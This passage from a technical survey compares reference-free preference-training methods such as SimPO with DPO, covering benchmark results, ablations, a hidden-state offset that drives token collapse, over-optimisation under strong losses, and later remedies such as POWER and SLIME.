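The Arena-Hard gains need more caution because that score has no length correction. Across the four set-ups, SimPO's gains were larger where its answers were longer relative to DPO's, and the smallest gain came where its answers were shorter. Four points can't establish a cause, but they are consistent with length having contributed. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were up to 26% longer than DPO's in three of the four set-ups. Length normalisation removes one incentive to write more but doesn't guarantee short answers.

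Better data narrowed the gap between SimPO and DPO. When the team replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, and retrained Llama 3 Instruct, the two methods tied on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate at 47.5%. SimPO still led 53.7% to 48.2% after length control, and the two were close on Arena-Hard. The best model, trained with SimPO from Google's Gemma 2 9B, reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, against 67.8% with DPO and 51.1% before preference training. On Arena-Hard it scored 59.1%, against 58.9% with DPO.

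That 72.4% score placed a model with 9 billion parameters above GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 55.0% on the same leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote, SimPO training raised the model from 36th place to 25th. The model did improve, but the AI-judged score overstated its standing.

### Which changes account for the gains

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's components one at a time and also added them to DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

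| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the target margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without length normalisation, SimPO did worse than DPO in both set-ups and produced long, repetitive text. It learned little from pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter, and on average it still gave the rejected answer in those pairs the higher reward. Removing the reference model is therefore harmful on its own.

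In the Mistral-Base set-up, DPO with length normalisation scored within half a point of SimPO, a difference smaller than the sampling error. Most of the gain in this set-up seems to come from the normalisation, which a developer could add while keeping the reference model. The preference pairs there had a strong length bias, so there was a lot for normalisation to correct.

Mistral-Instruct gave the opposite result. The chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths, and adding normalisation to DPO lowered its score by five points. SimPO without its margin still beat plain DPO by four points, so dropping the reference model does appear to have helped here, provided that the loss used averages. The two set-ups differ in starting model and data, so the experiments do not show which of these matters.

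The margin's effect is a small example of over-optimisation. As $\gamma$ grew, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers, which Meng and colleagues note can eventually lead to degeneration. The weight in the gradient may explain why. In the later states of the worked example, the lead is 2.4, so the pair has a weight of 0.20 when $\gamma$ is 1 but would have a weight of 0.65 if $\gamma$ were 3. With the larger margin, training would therefore keep pushing the two answers apart long after the model had ranked them correctly.

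### Savings in time and memory

Dropping the reference model should also reduce the memory and time needed for training, and early papers claimed large savings. Xu and colleagues wrote that DPO needs twice the memory and twice the processing time because it holds and runs two models. By the estimates in the previous section, this overstates the overhead several times over. In their own experiments, they trained only 12 million added parameters on top of a frozen 13-billion-parameter model, so the reference would have needed only a second copy of those 12 million.

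Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO halves the number of forward passes, from four to two per pair. This cuts the computation in each step by about a quarter when the backward pass is included. ORPO saves more if it also replaces the earlier round of supervised fine-tuning.

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with a standard DPO implementation on eight H100 chips in the Llama-3-Base set-up. SimPO needed about 20% less time and 10% less memory per chip. Both figures are close to the earlier estimates.

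According to a footnote in the same paper, DPO can match SimPO's memory use if the developer runs the reference model separately, though this is uncommon. Storing the reference model's scores in advance saves no computation in a single one-epoch run, since the model has to score every pair once either way, but the extra time becomes negligible over a whole tuning search.

Tuning SimPO can take more time than its faster runs save. The team's search ranges for DPO covered three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, giving 12 combinations. For SimPO, they covered two values of $\beta$, six of $\gamma$ and the same four learning rates, giving 48. Even with each SimPO run taking 20% less time, a full search over its ranges would take about three times as long as one for DPO. The larger search may also have favoured SimPO in the comparison.

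### What stands in for the constraint

SimPO has no reference model, so its $\beta$ only sets how quickly a pair's weight falls as the chosen and rejected answers' average log-probabilities per token move apart. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the weight reaches 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by about 2.0 per token, which makes its tokens typically seven times as likely as the rejected answer's. With $\beta$ at 10 and $\gamma$ at 3, which the team used with the ArmoRM labels, a lead of 0.6 is enough. A larger $\beta$ therefore still reduces drift, because each pair's weight becomes small at a smaller lead.

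For everything else, Meng and colleagues rely on the training procedure. They credit a small learning rate, preference data from many domains, and the tendency of large models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They also trained for a single epoch, which had worked best for all the methods in preliminary tests. They report that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small, but they measured it on the dataset's chosen answers, so it gives little information about drift in the text the policy writes itself.

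The learning rate matters most among these. The next table shows the results of the team's retraining of Llama 3 8B Instruct at three rates. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.000001 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

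Doubling the learning rate from the middle setting added nine points on AlpacaEval 2, but the model lost about 20 points on grade-school mathematics and seven on general knowledge. The team had already released the model trained at the doubled rate, and ran this test after users complained about it. A developer who chose the learning rate by win rate alone would have picked the same rate. With Pythia-1B, a weaker model, there was even less room to raise the rate. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) found that SimPO over-optimised at a rate of 0.000001 with every margin tested, and did much better at a fifth of that rate.

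Other methods also lower mathematics scores. The GSM8K scores below were measured in the four original set-ups with a different version of the test, so they are not comparable with those above.

| Set-up | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
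| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 64.6% |

SimPO lowered the score in all four set-ups, and by more than DPO in two of them. ORPO scored higher than both in three, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its NLL term. They suspect that SimPO widens the margin without making correct solutions more likely. They also mention the training data and mismatched chat formats as possible causes of the lower scores.

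Adding an NLL term to SimPO supports the first explanation. In the set-up with ArmoRM labels, the term raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. Gemma 2 is an exception to the pattern. Its mathematics score hardly changed under SimPO, and the choice of learning rate made little difference. The team could not explain why.

No single setting suits every model. The best $\gamma$ was 1.6 for Mistral-Base and 0.3 for Mistral-Instruct. A pair's weight falls to one half when the lead reaches $\gamma/\beta$, which is 0.8 per token for Mistral-Base and 0.12 for Mistral-Instruct. *SimPER*, a later reference-free method, aims to avoid this tuning with a loss that has no settings of its own. The loss uses each answer's inverse perplexity, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

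Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that without explicit regularisation SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, where the loss is low but the text degenerates. They also note that the method does nothing specific for safety or honesty, and that UltraFeedback focuses mainly on helpfulness.

### A derivation from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Meng and colleagues motivated SimPO by intuition and experiment, and listed the lack of a deeper theory among its limitations. Çağatan and Akgün supplied a partial one in 2025. They start from an objective that replaces RLHF's KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading probability over many answers:

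$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The steps then follow those for DPO. The optimal policy is proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)$, with no reference probability in front. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

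As before, $Z(x)$ cancels, and Bradley–Terry yields the loss $-\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log [\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\big)$, which contains no reference model.

This loss is identical to the first term of CPO, because a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution equals an entropy bonus apart from a constant. The derivation therefore explains how a preference loss can do without a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün say that the two features that set SimPO apart, length normalisation and the target margin, do not follow from the derivation and are practical additions. In the ablations above, SimPO without length normalisation, which is the derived loss plus a margin, scored below DPO.

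Length normalisation is also hard to add to the derivation afterwards. Çağatan and Akgün describe it as scaling $\alpha$ by the length of the answer. But the second term in the reward would then become $(\beta/|y|)\log Z(x)$, which no longer cancels when the answers differ in length. Im and colleagues instead write SimPO's reward with the length-normalised likelihood, which has its own normaliser, in place of the policy's probability. That makes the scores consistent, but the model does not sample its text from the length-normalised likelihood.

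The entropy objective has another problem as a description of SimPO. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.1, its optimal policy can make the best answer at most about 22,000 times as likely as the worst. Random strings of tokens outnumber sensible answers by a far larger factor, so the optimal policy would produce almost only gibberish. Under a KL penalty, such strings stay rare because the reference model gives them tiny probabilities. In SimPO, that protection has to come from starting with a fine-tuned model and taking small steps that do not move it very far.

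Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the target margin takes over part of the reference model's role, as a fixed version of $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$. To check this, they tracked the log-ratio of the reference probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers while training Pythia-1B with DPO. It stayed within a fairly narrow range, which fits the idea that one constant could replace it. But they plotted batch averages, which hide the differences between individual pairs. A fixed margin ignores those differences, so it can't be lower for pairs that were hard for the starting model.

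## How well reference-free training holds up

SimPO has no reference model, so it relies on a small learning rate, varied data and a single epoch to keep the policy near its starting point. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much depends on these restraints by relaxing them and training DPO alongside for comparison. The tests mostly use base models, which have had pretraining but no supervised fine-tuning.

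Most of the experiments used a method closely related to SimPO. Both methods score an answer by its average log-probability per token, but this one has no target margin, and its $\beta$ is 0.12, while SimPO's is usually 2 or more. The main training set had 5,383 lists, each ranking four answers to a driving situation by how serious the physical consequences would be.

After 504 training steps, Llama 2 7B ranked the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of the samples it generated were degenerate, typically repeating "textt", a token the original model would almost never have produced. Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen of them collapsed within six times the original training budget, either onto a single token or onto forms of one word, such as "crash".

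### A shift that both answers share

Li and colleagues traced the collapse to the model's final hidden state. At each position in a rejected answer, they subtracted the base model's hidden state from the trained model's, then averaged the differences over positions and answers. They call this average the common-mode offset, and it pointed in almost the same direction for every prompt. The offsets for chosen and rejected answers had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.996, where 1 means identical directions.

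A short calculation shows why a preference loss does little to stop such a shift. Since a token's score is the dot product of the hidden state and the token's vector $w_v$, moving every hidden state by $\delta$ adds $w_v \cdot \delta$ to it. For a small shift, an answer's average log-probability $a(y)$ changes by about

$$g_y \cdot \delta, \qquad g_y = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \big(w_{y_t} - \bar w_t\big)$$

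where $\bar w_t$ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities at position $t$. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers changes by $(g_{y_w} - g_{y_l}) \cdot \delta$. Averaged over a dataset, the loss therefore constrains a small shared shift in only one direction, and the hidden state of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions.

A large shift can do great damage and still cancel out of the loss. Suppose a rare token's score starts 20 below the most likely token's, and the shift raises it by 30 relative to that token. The rare token's score is now 10 higher, so the other token's log-probability falls by about 10. If this happens at every position in both answers, each answer's log-probability falls by about 10 per token and the gap between them stays the same.

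Li and colleagues measured this effect by adding the trained offset to the base model's hidden states. In four collapsing runs, the offset lowered the log-probabilities of both answers by 15 to 65 nats per token. (One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) The gap between the answers changed by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats.

Supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen driving answers also produced an offset common to both kinds of answer, but it raised no token's score by more than 3.4. The ranking loss seems to turn the offset towards a particular token, because raising that token's score is an easy way to make rejected answers less likely.

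### From a shift to a collapse

An offset that appears alongside a collapse need not be its cause, so the team intervened on it in four ways.

The researchers split each change in the hidden state into an offset shared across positions and a part specific to that position. Adding only the shared offset to the base model made the dominant token the top prediction at nearly every position in the rejected answers, while adding only the specific part rarely did. Injecting the offset into a base model during generation made the model collapse on every held-out prompt. Random directions of the same length caused no collapse.

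In another test, the team changed the training by subtracting the offset when computing the rejected answers' scores, so pointing the offset at one token no longer lowered those scores. The Llama 2 model still developed a long offset, but the offset no longer favoured a single token, and the model did not collapse in the main driving experiment.

Finally, they subtracted half of the offset's effect on the token scores in a model that had already collapsed. This cut the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Lowering only the dominant token's score left 22% of the samples degenerate, because another rare token became dominant. The repaired model wrote normal text but did not produce the required answer format, which it had never learned. These tests are strong evidence that the shared offset causes this kind of collapse.

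The tests also reveal a threshold. Let $m_t$ be the lead that the base model gives its favourite token over the future dominant token at position $t$, and let $g_t$ be the boost that the offset gives the dominant token relative to that favourite. Li and colleagues call the ratio the dose:

$$D_t = \frac{g_t}{m_t}$$

In the example above, the dose is 30/20, or 1.5. With a boost of 10, the dose would be 0.5 and the rare token would still trail by 10, so the text would hardly change. This is why a model's text can seem normal for most of training and then degrade quickly. In the nine models the team tracked every 50 steps, the share of positions where the dominant token was the top choice rose from under 10% to more than half within 100 to 300 steps.

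A dose above one appears to be necessary, but not sufficient, for a token to lead at most positions. Across 510 checkpoints, no token with a median dose below one did so. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the fragment "e" reached a median dose of 2.75 and led at only 29% of positions, and the text stayed nearly as fluent as before.

The tokens that came to dominate here typically started 17 to 39 nats below the model's most likely token. This differs from the squeezing effect, which gives more probability to tokens that are already likely.

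### How far each loss keeps pushing

SimPO and DPO also produce a common-mode offset. Li and colleagues explain why some losses cause a collapse and others don't by how large a gap each loss asks for, which they call its demand. The push from a sigmoid loss never quite reaches zero, so they measure demand at the point where the push has fallen to about 1% of its strength at zero margin, which is a scaled margin of 5. In nats per token, this gives

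$$\text{demand}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = \frac{5+\gamma}{\beta}, \qquad \text{demand}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{5}{\beta\,|y|}$$

The collapsing loss, with $\gamma$ at 0 and $\beta$ at 0.12, has a demand of 42, so it keeps widening the gap until the chosen answer's tokens are typically around $10^{18}$ times as likely as the rejected answer's. SimPO, with $\beta$ at 2.5 and $\gamma$ at 1, has a demand of 2.4, which makes them 11 times as likely. DPO sums over the whole answer, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 and an average of 182 tokens, its demand is only 0.3. The ratio of the chosen answer's token probabilities to the rejected answer's needs to rise about a third above its value under the reference model.

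The team compared the losses on 15,700 pairs from UltraFeedback. The base runs made three passes over these pairs, and the long runs made nine. Three passes cover as many examples as three-quarters of an epoch in SimPO's own recipe. The win rate is the share of 300 held-out prompts on which a public reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than its starting model's. "LoRA" marks runs that trained only small added matrices.

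| Loss | Starting model | Demand | Degenerate samples, base budget | Degenerate samples, triple budget | Win rate, base budget | Win rate, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsing loss, LoRA | Llama 2 7B | 42 | 99% | not run | 25% | not run |
| Same loss with a reference, LoRA | Llama 2 7B | 42 | 99% | 99% | 26% | 17% |
| SimPO, LoRA | Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 0.7% | 28% | 7% | 6% |
| SimPO, all weights | Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 0.7% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
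| SimPO, all weights | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | 30% | 86% | 13% | 3% |
| SimPO, all weights | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 3.0 | 1.3% | 0% | 63% | 34% |
| DPO, LoRA | Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 3% | 1% | 68% | 66% |

The longer training left DPO almost unchanged. SimPO from a base model did badly even at the base budget. Hardly any of Llama 2's samples counted as degenerate at that budget, but its answers had turned into strings of unrelated words, which the usual measures miss because they detect repetition. At triple the budget, with all the weights being trained, the dose passed one and most samples degenerated.

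The long DPO run trained only LoRA matrices, so it is most fairly compared with the SimPO run that had 28% degenerate samples, not the runs that had 80% and 86%. The win rates differ just as much in that comparison, at 66% against 6%.

SimPO's developers never recommended applying it to a base model. The sixth row is closer to normal use, since it starts from their own fine-tuned checkpoint and uses their published settings. This model did not collapse in either run, but its win rate fell from 63% after the shorter run to 34% after the longer one. A second reward model gave almost the same figures. The starting checkpoint assigned a typical token in the trained model's answers a probability of 26% after the shorter run and 2% after the longer one.

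Quality therefore fell under SimPO without collapse, much as it does when DPO over-optimises. The longer run made nine passes over the data, whereas SimPO's recipe uses one, and Li and colleagues did not train DPO from the same checkpoint. So the result shows that SimPO needs a limit on training, but not that it needs a stricter one than DPO.

### Was the missing reference model to blame?

Adding a reference model to the collapsing loss did not prevent the collapse. The reference log-probabilities are constants, so they change where each pair starts but not how far the loss keeps pushing it. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO is protected by how little its loss requires, not by its reference model.

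The first half of that conclusion is less secure than the second. When the team used averaged scores and raised $\beta$ to 10, demand was only 0.5, close to DPO's, but the text still degraded into unrelated words. When they used DPO's summed scores and lowered $\beta$ to as little as 0.0003, demand was about 90, but the dose never passed one. Something besides demand must distinguish the two kinds of loss.

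Either summing the log-probabilities or using a reference model could explain the result, and the experiments can't separate the two. The team added a reference model to the loss with a demand of 42, but not to SimPO. A reference model may be useless against a loss that pushes that hard and still help with SimPO's milder failure.

The extra terms researchers have proposed for DPO did not reliably prevent the collapse either. The team added three of them to the loss that had led to the collapse and trained Llama 2 on the driving lists for 1,512 steps. With an NLL term, one rare token received 71% of the probability that training took from the base model's choices. The share was 78% with N-DPO and 81% with DPO-Positive.

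The text degraded less than these figures suggest. With the NLL term, 2% of samples were degenerate, compared with 18% and 24% for the other two. Li and colleagues found that an NLL term can move the problem to positions after the end of the desired answer, where the term has no influence. The NLL term worked well on UltraFeedback, where a model trained with the same loss won 64% of comparisons with the base model, nearly as many as with DPO.

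The team's remedy subtracts the offset from the rejected answers' scores during training and penalises either the offset's length or its effect on the most favoured tokens. With an NLL term added, it prevented collapse on the driving data in four base models at up to triple the budget. On UltraFeedback it won 65% of comparisons with an NLL term at full weight, 52% with the term at a tenth of that weight, and 17% without it. Most of the quality there seems to come from imitating the chosen answers, and controlling the offset adds little as measured by the reward models.

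### Better ranking, worse text

In the longer SimPO run from the fine-tuned checkpoint, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 67% to 75% while the win rate fell by almost half. Similarly, across the 17 Llama 2 runs on UltraFeedback, the reward model tended to prefer a run's text to the base model's less often when the run ranked held-out answers more accurately. The rank correlation was −0.78, and −0.79 with a second reward model.

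Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between ranking accuracy and quality under DPO. The strong negative relation here probably reflects the choice of runs, which include several collapsed models and differ mainly in how hard the loss pushes the model. Pushing harder both raises ranking accuracy and damages the text. The correlation is a good reason not to choose between losses by ranking accuracy, but it doesn't mean better ranking harms models in general.

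The offset may offer an earlier warning. In seven of nine collapsing models, the token that came to dominate was among the eight the offset favoured most before the takeover, in one case 1,200 steps before. Measuring the offset requires only the trained and original checkpoints. Li and colleagues have computed it only after training finished, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise in healthy runs. They repeated their main settings with two more random seeds and ran everything else once.

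### An entropy bonus in online training

SimPO trains on answers that somebody else has collected, which limits what the policy can exploit. Çağatan and Akgün, who derived a simplified form of SimPO from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, also tested that objective online, where the policy writes new answers throughout training. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, the Reddit summaries and a simpler relative of PPO that needs no critic. In place of a KL penalty, each answer earned a bonus for being improbable under the policy:

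$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the score from a separate reward model. Dividing by length stops the policy from increasing its bonus just by writing longer responses.

With a KL penalty, training worked at a learning rate of 0.000001. With the entropy bonus, models of all three sizes quickly over-optimised at that rate. Lowering the rate to a tenth of that gave stable training for the 1B and 6.9B models. The 1B model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero, so the improvement came from the low learning rate. The 2.8B model over-optimised at every strength of the bonus, even at a twentieth of the original rate, and never improved on its starting point.

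Once a policy starts to drift, the KL penalty pulls it back towards normal text, while the entropy bonus slightly rewards the drift. Suppose the policy begins to write 50-token strings of gibberish, each with a log-probability of −150 under the policy and −400 under the reference model. A KL penalty with $\beta$ at 0.05 would take 12.5 off the reward for each string. The entropy bonus would add 0.15, compared with 0.05 for a fluent answer with a log-probability of −50.

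To check whether the entropy term was at fault, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, so that the policy lost reward for improbable answers. This prevented over-optimisation in the 1B model at the higher learning rate, where the bonus had failed, but not in the 2.8B model. Very tight limits on the size of each policy update did not help the 2.8B model either.

They ran each configuration once, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model fared worst. The result is also weak evidence about SimPO as people use it, because SimPO never scores the policy's own text, but it is evidence against the idea that entropy keeps SimPO stable. Çağatan and Akgün instead attribute its stability to the fixed data and the target margin, and conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation in offline training.

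### One misleading label

A small theoretical example also shows that a reference model may not be enough. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) consider three answers, some covered well by the preference data and others hardly at all. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose true reward is a full point lower still has a 27% chance of winning a single comparison. If the worse answer wins and that comparison is the only evidence about it, the data cannot correct the mistake.

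Reward hacking can be divided into two types. In Type I, a poor answer wins its only comparison by luck, and training makes the model much more likely to give that answer. In Type II, a good answer loses its only comparison, and training worsens a model that already favoured that answer.

In a case constructed for Type I reward hacking, DPO, IPO and SimPO all fall short of the best possible policy by more than 0.15, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 10%. So does χPO when $\beta$ is at most 1/3. They fall short even though the best answer is well covered and the best policy is close to the reference model. In the Type II case, training starts from the best policy, yet DPO, DPO with an NLL term and SimPO all fall more than 0.1 below it, again with a probability of at least 10%. IPO and χPO do the same when $\beta$ is at most 1.

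The loss raises the probability of an answer that won by chance relative to the answer it beat, whatever probabilities the reference model gave them. Adding an NLL term can help with Type I, because the good answer wins many other comparisons and each win raises its probability. It can't help with Type II, because there the term raises the probability of the answer that won by chance.

These proofs assume that each answer's score can be adjusted independently, so evidence about similar answers can't offset a mistake about one of them. In a language model, training on one answer also changes the scores of similar ones, which should soften the effect of a single bad label. But nearly every pair in a real preference dataset has only one label.

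The method that Rashidinejad and Tian propose, POWER, is close to SimPO with an NLL term. With $a(y)$ again as the average log-probability per token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{POWER}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\Big(a(y_w) - a(y_l) + \tfrac{1}{|y_w|} - \tfrac{1}{|y_l|}\Big)\right)\right] - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[a(y_w)\big]$$

For answers of 200 and 100 tokens, the length terms come to only −0.005, so the main difference from SimPO without a target margin is the NLL term, which has weight $\eta$. POWER solves the Type I example but not the Type II one.

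For Type II reward hacking, the researchers add dynamic labels, which gradually replace each recorded preference label with the value at which that pair's gradient would be zero. Well-covered pairs update the model before their labels change much, whereas the labels of poorly covered pairs change first, so the model stays near its starting preferences on those pairs. This protects the initial model without a reference model in the loss.

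### SimPO and DPO in other hands

Rashidinejad and Tian also compared POWER, with dynamic labels, against other methods on Llama 3 8B. They used four set-ups, with prompts from UltraFeedback or the smaller HelpSteer2 dataset. The preference pairs were existing ones ("Base") or ones the model had written ("Instruct"). The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

| Set-up | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, POWER | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, POWER |
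|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Base | 18.5% | 25.4% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 13.7% | 21.5% |
| HelpSteer2, Instruct | 40.9% | 43.2% | 47.2% | 29.6% | 32.6% | 34.8% |
| UltraFeedback, Base | 22.5% | 24.4% | 27.0% | 13.3% | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| UltraFeedback, Instruct | 44.2% | 43.2% | 49.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% | 41.5% |

SimPO beat DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in three of the four set-ups, which supports its developers' reported results. In the fourth, it scored slightly lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and almost 12 points lower on Arena-Hard.

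Length probably accounts for part of that gap. Without length control, SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate in the last set-up was only 37.3%, while DPO's hardly changed, at 43.6%. This suggests that SimPO's answers were shorter, which would lower its score on Arena-Hard.

A comparison by researchers with no stake in SimPO found smaller differences. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on safety and helpfulness data and tested it on prompts from a different dataset. They also included length-normalised DPO, the variant that the developers of Limite 1B later used:

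$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w)/|y_w| - \Delta(y_l)/|y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

As in the DPO loss, $\Delta(y)$ is the shift in an answer's log-probability from the reference model's value. The method is SimPO with a target margin that varies by pair, as in plain DPO, instead of a fixed one. The target equals $\beta$ times the gap between the reference model's average log-probabilities for the two responses. With $\beta$ at 2 and reference averages of −0.8 and −1.0, the target is 0.4. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that this makes the method less sensitive to wrong labels, since the target is small when the reference averages are close and zero when they are equal.

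The next table gives results at each method's best settings, with an older public reward model as the judge.

| Measure | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the fine-tuned starting model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Win rate against the dataset's chosen answers | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Mean length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

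DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO perform similarly at their best settings. SimPO's lead may be partly due to its larger search, which covered 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, compared with five values of $\beta$ for DPO and six for length-normalised DPO. The differences grew at worse settings. DPO beat SimPO in 47.5% of direct comparisons when both used their best settings, and in 44.3% when both used settings at the 75th percentile. A developer who can do only a few training runs is therefore more likely to get a good model from one of the length-normalised methods.

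SimPO also stayed closer to the starting model than DPO did at these settings, despite having no reference model. The best length-normalised DPO run stayed closest. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend length-normalised DPO where drift could damage other abilities, though they did not test any of those abilities.

Two other comparisons favour keeping a reference. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, tested DPO, SimPO, length-normalised DPO and PPO. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall, and the developers used it for their final models. SimPO averaged 51.8 and 52.9 at two settings, while a PPO run averaged 54.5.

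*The Alignment Paradox* compares DPO and SimPO on factual accuracy across 22,267 questions, after one epoch of training on 3,000 preference pairs. Mistral 7B Instruct's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 47.1% with DPO and to 45.4% with SimPO. The number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 1,615 to 1,641 with DPO and to 1,687 with SimPO. The paper attributes DPO's smaller losses to its reference model. But SimPO was tested with only one target margin and under the same training conditions as DPO. Its learning rate was five times the highest that Meng and colleagues had tried in their own test of the setting, and SimPO is known to lose accuracy when the rate is too high.

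### Why the rankings differ

Tuning alone can change which method scores higher. Rashidinejad and Tian's last set-up follows the one Meng and colleagues used for Llama 3 Instruct, with the same starting model and source of prompts. SimPO scored 43.2% on AlpacaEval 2 in their run, while Meng and colleagues had reported 44.7% with one reward model and 53.7% with a stronger one. The ten-point gap between the lowest and highest of these scores is larger than nearly all the reported gaps between SimPO and DPO. Researchers who introduce a method usually tune it more carefully than its rivals, and both teams had a method of their own to promote.

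The starting model matters even more when the loss has no reference, because it is then the only guide to what normal text looks like. Li and colleagues' SimPO runs did far worse from base models than from a fine-tuned one. The lack of supervised fine-tuning may not fully explain this, since DPO did well from a base model.

Evaluations also measure different things. SimPO scores well on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which use AI judges. *Tulu 3* averages results over a broad set of tests, and *The Alignment Paradox* counts correct facts. SimPO's gains in style do not necessarily raise scores on these last two measures, while its losses in mathematics and factual recall lower them.

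Which method works better can depend on the data. Dividing by length helps when chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, as in Lai and colleagues' therapy dialogues, but it can hurt performance when the lengths are similar, as it did with DPO on Mistral Instruct.

None of these comparisons shows whether the reference model is worth the resources it uses, because SimPO also differs from plain DPO in its length normalisation and margin. Length-normalised DPO is a better control because it differs from SimPO only in how it sets the margin. SimPO performed slightly better than length-normalised DPO in Ahrabian and colleagues' comparison, but worse in *Tulu 3*.

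Most open models whose developers describe their preference training in detail were trained with a frozen reference model. Besides *Tulu 3*, the Ling models used a form of DPO in 2025. Even Limite 1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters, kept the reference when it was trained with length-normalised DPO in November 2026. These reports are too few to show what most developers choose.

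## Safeguards added back to reference-free objectives

SimPO's loss falls whenever the preferred answer's average log-probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, even if both answers become less likely. Researchers have since tried to prevent this and have found other faults in SimPO's length normalisation and token weighting. Most of their remedies still train without a reference model, but some reintroduce it.

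### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov describe a loss with three terms in *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026). Let $a(y)$ again be an answer's average log-probability per token, $G = a(y_w) - a(y_l)$ the gap between the two answers, and $p_t$ the probability of a token in the rejected answer. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLIME}} = -\lambda_w\, a(y_w) + \frac{\lambda_l}{|y_l|}\sum_{t} \mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log p_t - \delta\big)^{q} + \max(0,\, m_h - G)\;\sigma\big(\kappa(m_s - G)\big)$$

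where $\mathrm{softplus}(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$. The first term is an NLL term, which anchors the chosen answer. The second penalises the model when tokens in the rejected answer become too improbable. With $\delta$ at 1.25, this penalty starts to matter when a token's probability falls below about 29%, and the exponent $q$, set to 2.5, makes it grow steeply after that.

The last term widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, using two margins. Its push weakens as the gap nears the soft margin $m_s$, set to 1.0, and stops at the hard margin $m_h$, set to 1.5, where the chosen answer's tokens are typically 4.5 times as likely as the rejected answer's. SimPO's push also weakens as the gap grows, but never reaches zero.

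The table applies SLIME's default settings to the earlier SimPO example, assuming that every token has its answer's average log-probability.

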